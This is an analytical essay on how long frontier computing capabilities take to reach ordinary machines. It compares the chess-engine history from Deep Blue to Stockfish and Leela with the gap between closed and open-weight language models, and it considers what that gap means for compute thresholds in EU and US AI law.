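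That factor still correctly measures what users gained, but it is a less reliable forecast. Programmers with only the testing capacity of 2013 would probably have found fewer of those improvements, and nobody has measured how many fewer. It is also unclear whether Stockfish or AlphaZero used more development compute. Coulom thought copying AlphaZero would take less effort than volunteers had already spent on Stockfish, but Milos disagreed, partly because a graphics card uses about 250 watts and a processor core only 10 to 15.

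### Was it hardware progress after all?

Some chess programmers think neural engines should count as hardware progress. In 2025, mclane argued that neural networks became important in chess only because graphics cards were powerful enough to make use of them, and that NNUE was a side effect of Leela.

The history of neural chess programs gives this some support, because programmers tried the idea long before it succeeded. Silver and colleagues describe NeuroChess, a 1995 program that scored positions with a neural network. It won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program, with both searching two plies. KnightCap reached master level in 2000, and by 2016 DeepChess played like a strong grandmaster. All three used alpha-beta search, and until AlphaZero no neural engine could compete with engines that used faster, hand-written evaluations.

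Training AlphaZero on 1990s computers would have been infeasible. According to Milos, a first-generation TPU can perform 92 trillion operations per second, so 5,000 of them could perform about 1.5 × 10^22 operations in nine hours. Even if they achieved only a tenth of that, a PC performing 200 million operations per second would need about 240,000 years to do the same work.

A finished network can run on a much smaller computer than the one that trained it. Hippke estimates that Leela would play at about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium at a tournament pace. If the estimate is right, a home computer from the time of Deep Blue's victory could have used a neural network to play better than Kasparov. The estimate is rough, since Hippke did not run Leela on a real Pentium or limit the memory to what one had. Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing power to reach 3000. Hippke also found that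 Leela lost more strength than Stockfish 8 on slower processors, and warned that the oldest machines might be unable to run a large network at all.

NNUE weakens the objection further because it runs without a graphics card. Another participant pointed out to mclane that Stockfish has never used one to play. The trick of updating the first layer is purely algorithmic, and the processors that ran it in 2020 had been on sale for years. The first NNUE networks may not have needed enormous training runs either, since their data came from moderately deep searches by an ordinary engine. A large laboratory might have built a crude version much earlier, though nobody has tested this.

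John Kominek's reply to mclane seems the most sensible. Kominek described Stockfish as the product of "effectively a supercomputer cluster", although its developers write it mainly for desktops, laptops and phones, and doubted that anyone could fully separate hardware's contribution from software's. This separation has limited importance for the delay. An owner of an old PC gets a stronger engine without buying anything, so for the owner the gain is all software, even though hardware progress on other people's computers helped produce it.

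### Engines in 2026

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates the release of Stockfish 19 to 5 September 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 over Stockfish 17. Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

Chess engines now run on a very wide range of hardware. On the fastest machines, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, more than twice Deep Blue's speed. Its developers say that even on old or cheap computers, it is stronger than any human.

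Leela has stayed close to the top. Version 0.32.1 is level with Stockfish 18 on Banks's Fischer Random list and is the only engine in the top ten listed with a graphics card. Schröder reports in *Leela the forgotten engine* that the same version finished 40 points ahead of Stockfish 17.1 in a match of 3,000 fast games. The result of such a match depends on which graphics card the tester gives Leela and how many processor cores Stockfish gets, so it cannot settle which engine is better.

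Stockfish has won every TCEC season since NNUE arrived. It beat Reckless 59–41 in the final of January to April 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Reckless, a relative newcomer, also leads Banks's Fischer Random list with 4101 points. Leela finished third in the top division and missed the final.

Other neural engines play well with very little search. Leela's current networks reportedly reach grandmaster level when they evaluate only one position per move. *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0* lists an option called "policyhead" that plays the move the network gives the highest probability.

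In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025), Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues trained a small engine of this kind on four graphics cards, using five million positions that Stockfish had already scored. The engine looks six plies ahead but keeps only the three most promising positions at each step. They estimated its rating at 2593 from games against Stockfish set to limited strengths. With a two-ply search, it reached 2115.

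If each position has 35 legal moves, the six-ply search evaluates about 560 positions per move. In Hippke's experiments, Stockfish 8 needed about 25,000 to reach a similar rating, although the two rating scales are not the same. But the network has 41 million weights and processes each position as 77 symbols, so it needs about 6 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one position and over 3 trillion to choose a move. If each position took about 1,000 processor cycles, Stockfish 8 would need perhaps 25 million cycles per move. On a cheap computer without a graphics card, a deep search with a fast evaluation still plays chess much better.

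## The same delay measured in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need far more hardware to train than to run, as AlphaZero did. But running one usually still takes a machine far bigger than a home computer, and most of the leading companies keep their models' weights private. There are therefore two delays to measure: the time until anyone can download a model as capable as an earlier frontier model, and the time until such a model runs on a home computer.

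An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download for free, can still be too large to run on a desktop computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as by far the largest open-weight model. Even with each parameter compressed to about half a byte, Kimi K3 needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, as much as 47 top gaming graphics cards combined.

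### Until anyone can download it

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. (Users can reach a closed model only through its developer.) The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

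Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on 3 December, so by then the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were between two and six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

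The gap grows daily until a better open model appears, so a figure taken on an open model's launch day shows the gap at its smallest. It also leaves out abilities that had been waiting longer for an open model to match them. Claude Fable 5 reached 323 points in June. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model was still two points behind it on a related index on 1 September. Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly ahead of it in November. Fable 5's level of ability therefore took between 12 and 21 weeks to become downloadable, longer than Raschka's launch-day figure of nine weeks.

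The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions, into one score. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months.

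"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the gap rose to six months. Six months also fits the average score gap better. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

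The measured gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the method. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do this more aggressively than makers of closed ones. If so, the private tests are a better guide to what the models can do.

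Open models are also further behind in some skills than in others. Jaeho Lee and Barry measured cybersecurity ability for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compare this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

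*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months for two open models from 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap did not necessarily widen again by October, because AISI counts from each open model's release, while Epoch AI counts back from the present. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

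It is not clear whether the general gap is shrinking. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that it fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months in mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the gap on one index, which reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December itself, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

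All these figures start from the day the public could use a closed model. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that companies may have had equally capable models privately before then, so the delay from a capability's first appearance may be longer. A delay of four to seven months seems a fair estimate for general ability in 2026, though it could be eight to ten months on unfamiliar tests.

### Until it runs at home

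In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a home computer with a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as capable as the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier.

What a card can run depends mainly on its memory, which has to hold three things:

memory needed = parameters × 0.54 bytes + working memory for the text + overhead

The figure of 0.54 bytes assumes that the user compresses each parameter to about four bits. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). A text of about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 6.6 gibibytes, and overhead takes 2. That leaves 21.2 gibibytes, enough for about 40 billion parameters. For the previous top card, the RTX 4090, Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion.

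These limits are too high for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. At 20,000 tokens, the text takes about 15 gibibytes, which by the same calculation leaves room for only 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Users can run larger models by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory or compressing it further, but the answers become slower or worse.

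Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models within these limits and another to the frontier, then measured the average distance between them on four scales:

| Scale | What it measures | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Several benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
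| LM Arena | Elo ratings from users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

LM Arena is the closest of the four to a chess rating list, and it gives the longest delay. Its ratings also show an early example of models shrinking quickly. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, had 1275 points. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 had 1286 points with 27 billion parameters, 67 times fewer.

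Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the tests suggest. In its data, Microsoft's Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model from December 2024, scored 57.5 on GPQA-Diamond, well above the 49 of GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. But on LM Arena, which relies on users' votes, Phi-4 had only 1258 points, fewer than a version of GPT-4 from 18 months earlier. Those votes have biases too, but for Phi-4, using LM Arena instead of GPQA-Diamond changes the measured delay by a year or more.

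Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings that runs to October 2026, includes no newer estimate for gaming cards. Epoch AI's ECI scores allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 145 in February 2026. The frontier had reached that level in March or April 2025, so the delay was ten or eleven months if the downloadable version is as good as the hosted one. The score is uncertain by several points, which could change the delay by several months.

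One forecast implies a longer wait. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expected a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. By yaroslavvb's calculation, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which makes the total about 21 months. This is only one speaker's guess, but it concerns a model that can do longer and more varied work than the tests of 2025 required. Because the forecast assumes the same card, the whole gain would have to come from software.

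The models people run at home are still small. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on RTX 50-series cards.

The evidence for phones is thinner. Tunguz, an investor, reports that a version of Google's Gemma 4 that runs entirely on a phone matched GPT-4o after 23 months. The comparison uses HumanEval, an old set of short programming exercises, so it shows much less than a match in general ability would.

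### How fast the cost of a fixed ability falls

These delays are short because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, but researchers measure different costs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured what a user pays. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, and estimated how fast the total fell for a given score.

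The price fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On a software engineering benchmark it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points, the uncertainty range includes no decline. Earlier estimates based on the price per token ran as high as a factor of 1,000 a year. Those partly reflected a change in how models work, since a reasoning model can cost less per token and still cost more per answer.

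Prices fall because of lower profit margins and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. To exclude the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should already keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, and removing that leaves a roughly threefold algorithmic gain each year.

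Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, as with doublings in chess. For open models, algorithms account for ln 3.2 / ln 4.6, or about 77%, of the decline in price. For all models, algorithms account for about 70% of the decline on the science questions and 48% on mathematics, and cheaper hardware and competition explain the rest.

The result depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. With every open model included, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than falling hardware prices alone should have produced. The restricted sample is better for measuring the delay, because a buyer who wants a certain ability can ignore models that offer poor value.

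Prices also fell much faster at higher levels of ability, by a factor of 31 a year for the best GPQA-Diamond scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. In chess engines, too, efficiency factors grow with the level of play. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this happens in language models because developers of the more capable models make greater use of distillation and of designs that activate only part of the network for each token.

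Epoch AI combined ECI scores with estimates of each frontier model's training compute, then statistically separated the effect of more compute from that of better software. It found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An older estimate by Ho and colleagues, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, was a threefold fall each year.

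The sixfold decline is measured in operations rather than money, so it is entirely due to software. Software's share of total progress depends on how fast training compute grew over the same period. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If frontier training compute grew at that rate, software supplied 56% of the combined gain. That spending also covers serving customers, so the 56% is only roughly comparable to the third to a half that seems credible for chess.

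An analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 gives a much higher figure, 60 times a year. For each of about a dozen levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the analyst fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. A weighted average of the lines gives 57 times a year, which the analyst rounds to 60, and the median gives 16.

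The analysis drew several objections:

- The slopes vary absurdly. At one level compute fell twofold a year, and at another about 30,000-fold, so the average depends on how the analyst weights them.
- Some starting points may have been wasteful. A critic argued that companies had poured compute into Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look better. Without those two, the weighted average falls to 44 but the median stays at 16, and the critic conceded that they were not the main cause.
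- Later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions during training.
- Reasoning models use less training compute for a given score partly because they use more run-time compute.
- A small model may have learned from the output of a large one, and the analysis leaves out the large model's training.

That last objection matters for some purposes, but not for measuring the delay. By the time anyone is catching up with a frontier model, its developer has already paid to train it. Stockfish's users benefited in the same way from the games that volunteers had generated for Leela.

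The two sides ended up closer than the headline figure suggests. The analyst's overall estimate was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. The critic thought a factor of 3 was too low and forecast a decline by a factor of about 13 in a year for one specific level. A range of 6 to 20 is easier to defend than 60.

| Cost of a fixed level of ability | Decline per year | Time to halve | Causes included |
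|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running a benchmark | 5–10 times | 4–5 months | Algorithms, hardware, competition |
| The same for open models, hardware removed | 3 times | 8 months | Algorithms |
| Training compute, ECI | 6 times | 5 months | Algorithms |
| Training compute, median of fitted lines | 16 times | 3 months | Algorithms, including learning from other models |
| Training compute, weighted average | 60 times | 2 months | Algorithms, including learning from other models |

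In the chess comparisons, the compute needed for a given level of play halved every 0.8 to 3.7 years. Even the slowest rate in this table is slightly faster than the fastest chess rate.

### How far chess carries over

Ordinary desktops took eight to nine years to match Deep Blue, and about two to two and a half to match AlphaZero. AlphaZero is the better comparison for a language model, because both use most of their computing in training. Even two years is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the delay for language models on gaming cards.

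The delay should be longer for language models because a language model has to match its rival at programming, medicine, law and thousands of other things, while a chess engine only has to match its rival at chess. Small models and open models are further behind in some of these areas than in others. Apart from the cyber gap, Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

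Someone who needs only one ability may not have to wait that long. A developer can specialise a small model in one task at the expense of others, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts more investment in efficient open models for particular fields. A dangerous ability that doesn't depend on broad knowledge could therefore reach a home computer before general ability of the same standard does.

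Benchmark scores tend to make the delay look shorter than it is. Unlike Elo ratings, they have a maximum, and once the leaders are close to it, a follower can match their scores without matching their ability. Testers then replace the benchmark, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. SemiAnalysis therefore divides its history of open models into eras, starting with the four benchmarks that defined the frontier in 2023. Composite indices such as the ECI link old and new tests through models tested on both, much as SSDF's games link new chess programs to old ones. But developers can prepare a model for published questions more easily than they can prepare a chess engine for its opponents.

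Investment in language models is much larger than investment in chess engines, and it can both lengthen and shorten the delay. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Spending on this scale lengthens the delay by letting the leaders build models that followers cannot afford to copy immediately. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot's researchers were shocked to hear how much compute an average OpenAI researcher might have.

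However, investment also speeds up the search for cheaper methods, and when the frontier moves faster, the same gap in ability amounts to fewer months. An 8-point gap on the ECI is about seven months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. At 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning, it would be 16 months. On the evidence so far, the shortening effect has been stronger. Moonshot has stayed within about three months of the frontier on Raschka's measure, despite its smaller budget.

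Secrecy should lengthen the delay, as it did for Leela's developers. Most announcements of new language models reveal far less than DeepMind's first AlphaZero paper did.

But competitors can train their own models on a secret model's answers, much as Stockfish learned from Leela. Epoch AI lists this kind of distillation among the reasons home computers catch up so quickly. Open-model developers have also kept pace in the scale of their training. Secrecy has probably delayed followers by months rather than years.

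The largest difference from chess is that someone has to choose to release a language model's weights. PCs reached Deep Blue's level without IBM's help because commercial programmers could write their own engines. Training a language model near the frontier costs too much for hobbyists or small software firms. Nearly all the leading open models of 2026 came from a few companies, among them Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

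Those companies have commercial reasons to publish, which could change. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, the long-term future of these models depends more on economics than on ability. Governments could also intervene. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In the same weeks, a major American laboratory returned to publishing weights.

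So far these decisions have made the delay much shorter than the cost of training would suggest. If the companies stopped publishing models, people could keep the ones they had already downloaded, and programmers could go on making them smaller and faster. But matching newer frontier models would have to wait until someone willing to publish a model could afford to train one that good.

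## Calculating the delay, and what it does to compute thresholds

The delays measured so far run from a few months for language models to about twelve years for phones that matched Deep Blue. A simple formula explains much of that range using the size of the frontier machine's lead and the speed at which ordinary machines catch up.

Suppose that on the day a frontier machine first reaches some level of ability, it has R times the computing power of a commodity machine. Commodity hardware then gains h doublings of speed a year. Better algorithms also halve the compute needed for that level a times a year, which helps the commodity machine as much as a extra doublings of speed would. After t years the two gains together are worth a factor of 2^(ht) × 2^(at). The commodity machine catches up when this factor equals R, so

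delay = log2(R) / (h + a)

The numerator is the lead counted in doublings. A thousandfold lead is about ten doublings, because 2^10 = 1,024. The delay is the time the commodity machine takes to reach the frontier's starting level, although the frontier will usually have advanced by then.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the lead, so a lead of 10,000 lasts only a third longer than a lead of 1,000. The rate of progress matters much more, since doubling h + a halves the delay.

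### The formula applied to chess

Hippke compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13 and found three doublings from hardware and five from algorithms in eight years. That gives h = 0.375 and a = 0.625 doublings a year, or one a year in total, so a thousandfold lead would last ten years.

Home computers were improving faster in Deep Blue's time. Hyatt's figures for Crafty imply ten doublings of hardware speed between 1995 and 2010, or 0.67 a year. With the same value of a, the total is 1.29 doublings a year, and a thousandfold lead lasts 7.7 years.

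By Hsu's figures, Deep Blue was 600 to 1,400 times faster than a PC of its day. Closing that gap requires 9.2 to 10.5 doublings, which would take 7.1 to 8.1 years at the faster rate. Desktops actually took eight to nine years to catch up.

The agreement is closer than the inputs justify. The value of *a* comes from later engines that played at a much higher level. At the level of the 1995 computer championship, Christiano's comparison gave an efficiency factor of about 50 in 21 years, which is only 0.27 doublings a year. Using that figure raises the predicted delay to 10.7 years.

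Clock speeds support the higher value of a. The desktop that won the Mercosur Cup in 2005 ran at 3.5 GHz, 19 times the clock speed of the 180 MHz PC that Hsu compared with Deep Blue. If both chips did about the same work per cycle, the rest of the thousandfold gain must have come from better programs, which improved by a factor of about 50 in eight years. That is 0.7 doublings a year, slightly more than Stockfish's rate.

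The formula also works reasonably well for phones. In the 2014 match between Komodo and Shredder, the desktop was about 50 times faster than the phone, a lead of 5.6 doublings. At 1.29 doublings a year, the formula predicts that phones reach any given level 4.4 years after desktops. They reached Deep Blue's level roughly four years after desktops did.

The calculation overestimates the delay for AlphaZero. Stockfish on a four-core home computer needed about 150 more rating points to match it, or five doublings at 30 points per doubling. At one doubling a year, that should have taken five years, but it took 25 to 32 months. Stockfish was then gaining about 80 points a year, equivalent to 2.7 doublings a year from algorithms alone. Hippke's lower figure comes from games of 30 seconds or less, and efficiency factors grow with thinking time. So no single value of a fits all of chess, and near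 the frontier the right value can be several times higher than the average.

### If hardware or algorithms stood still

The table shows how long a thousandfold lead lasts under different assumptions.

| Assumption | h | a | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 2013 to 2021 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 10 |
| Faster hardware growth of the 1990s | 0.67 | 0.625 | 8 |
| 1990s hardware, slow algorithms | 0.67 | 0.27 | 11 |
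| 1990s hardware, no algorithmic progress | 0.67 | 0 | 15 |
| 2013 to 2021 hardware, no algorithmic progress | 0.375 | 0 | 27 |
| No hardware progress | 0 | 0.625 | 16 |

Stopping either hardware or software progress lengthens the delay a lot, but the capability still spreads. If commodity hardware had stopped improving in 2013, a thousandfold lead would have lasted 16 years rather than ten. The delay would probably have been even longer, because slower computers would have limited Stockfish's developers to fewer test games.

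Hardware progress alone would eventually be enough, since the frontier machine already reached the target using the algorithms of its day and enough compute. Algorithmic progress alone might not be enough, because there is presumably some minimum amount of computation below which no program can play at a given level. Experiments with Stockfish 8 on old processors indicate that PCs of 1997 were well above any such minimum for Deep Blue's level, but nobody knows where the minimum lies for most other abilities.

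A frontier developer can also lengthen the delay by spending more, but not by much. Each doubling of the initial lead adds 1/(h + a) years, which is a year at the rates of 2013 to 2021 and about nine months with the hardware growth of the 1990s. For language models, training requirements fall about sixfold a year, equivalent to 2.6 doublings of compute, and the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by about half a doubling a year. Doubling the budget therefore adds about four months.

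### Three developers with different budgets

The model of Pilz and colleagues describes the same process in terms of money. It has two steps:

operations = f_h(investment)

performance = f_a(operations)

Cheaper chips improve the first step, and better algorithms improve the second. These improvements correspond to h and a, except that h now measures operations per dollar.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access and performance effects with three kinds of developer. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a small AI company, spends a good deal but does not try to lead. The third is an individual or an academic group. Each keeps its budget constant, and a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

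- At the start, nobody can afford to train a model with Capability X.
- After the first round of efficiency gains, the large investor can. The other two also have better models than before, but not good enough ones.
- After the second round, the secondary actor can train one too. In the shorter version by Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large investor has by then found Capability Y, which is more dangerous than X.
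- After the third round, the individual can do it. The large investor and the secondary actor are by now well past that level.

The delay formula can add dates to the illustration. If the large investor spends $100 million (the reported upper figure for GPT-4), the secondary actor $1 million and the individual $10,000, the large investor's leads are 100-fold and 10,000-fold, or 6.6 and 13.3 doublings. At 3.1 doublings a year, roughly the rate for language models, the secondary actor gets Capability X after 2.1 years and the individual after 4.3. At the chess rate of one doubling a year, they would wait 6.6 and 13.3 years.

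Over those 4.3 years, the same gains have made the large investor's $100 million buy 10,000 times as much as it did when the investor first paid for Capability X. Efficiency gains therefore make old capabilities more widely available without enabling anyone to overtake the leader, at least while performance has no ceiling.

Heim and Pilz call the time before other groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period". Governments and companies can use it to prepare defences or decide whether to slow the spread, but only once they know the capability exists. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which rises smoothly, from capabilities, which can appear abruptly, and warn that a developer who does not test rigorously may overlook a dangerous capability. If a company takes a year to notice what its model can do, nearly half of the secondary actor's 2.1 years has passed.

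Pilz and colleagues also relax the assumptions behind their illustration, and each change has a counterpart in the formula.

AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, or 0.6 doublings a year, and most of the growth came from the largest investors. If followers' budgets stay flat, the initial lead is 0.6 doublings larger for each year's new capabilities, which then take about ten weeks longer to spread than the previous year's. The growth in investment does not lengthen the delay for capabilities that already exist.

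Developers do not all have access to the same improvements either. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If a follower has to rediscover a method, its *a* is smaller than the leader's, at least for a while.

Finally, followers do not have to train their own models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a spy steals them, others only need to find a machine that can run the model, which is much easier than training one. This is the main reason the delays for language models are so much shorter than the 2.1 and 4.3 years in the example.

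### How a fixed threshold ages

For a compute threshold, h drops out of the formula. Regulators count operations, whatever the operations cost, so cheaper chips do not change how many of them a given ability requires. Only algorithms do:

compute needed after t years = compute needed at first / r^t

Here r is the factor by which requirements fall each year.

If an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 operations, and the compute required falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for language models, the same ability needs 10^25 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23, operations after two years. In the Stockfish comparison, the compute required falls by a factor of only 2^0.625, or about 1.54, a year. At that rate, the ability would still need about 4.2 × 10^24 operations after two years.

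The chess rate of 1.54 is for run-time compute, while thresholds are set in training compute. The chess record contains no estimate of how fast the compute needed to train an engine of fixed strength has fallen, so the rate cannot predict how long a threshold will stay useful. It is only a comparison with a field where progress was slower.

| Yearly fall in requirements | Basis | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
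|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times | Stockfish 3 to 13, run-time compute | 6.5 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 5.3 years |
| 3 times | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Language models, Epoch AI's newer estimate | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 times | Language models, median of fitted lines | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |

At any of these rates, an ability that starts exactly at the threshold falls below it almost at once. The last column shows how long an ability that initially takes 10^26 operations would stay above a threshold of 10^25. At the sixfold rate, that is 15 months.

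Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the first training run above 10^25 operations. If it needed exactly 10^25, by December 2026 a developer could match it with about 1.6 × 10^23 operations at the threefold rate, or 1.2 × 10^22 at the sixfold rate. Both figures assume the trends continued beyond the years studied, but even a large error would leave them far below the threshold.

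At the same time, frontier developers keep training larger models, so more models exceed the threshold. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites an Epoch AI count of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations in June 2025, from 12 developers. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer unusual, and it stops covering new models with the ability that once seemed to justify it.

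### The thresholds in law in December 2026

The European Union sets two compute thresholds. Under guidelines from July 2025, a model that can generate text, images or video counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it. The Commission raised this threshold from 10^22 in the draft, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Above the more demanding threshold of 10^25 operations, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Rijo reports that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this second threshold.

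EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in May 2026 but did not change the higher threshold. It is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026. Under the same article, the Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

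In the United States, the states now set compute thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three that have enacted laws on frontier models: California, New York and Illinois. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure in the revoked federal order of 2023, and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York reached this position in March 2026, when the governor signed a version much closer to California's law and substantially different from the one signed in December 2025.

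| Law | Training operations | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower line | 10^23 | Rules for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, higher line | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Applied since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
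| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar, with yearly outside audits for large developers | Enacted in July 2026 |

The dates for California and New York, and the Illinois audit requirement, come from KPMG. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) confirms that Illinois adopted the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test as California and New York. California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November.

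The American compute threshold is ten times the EU's higher one. At the sixfold rate, algorithmic progress covers that difference in 15 months.

### What the thresholds leave out

Critics object that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traces the thresholds to a period when most progress came from pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. Pretraining needs scarce chips and energy that regulators can track, and researchers can roughly predict its results. If companies improve models through later training and longer reasoning instead, an important new ability could appear without a larger pretraining run. Caputo thinks the EU's wording, which refers to the cumulative computation used for training, would have to be read very broadly to cover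 the source of such gains.

California's law counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful answers), as well as from the original training run, towards its 10^26 threshold, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from this later training, so the compute used for it counts too.

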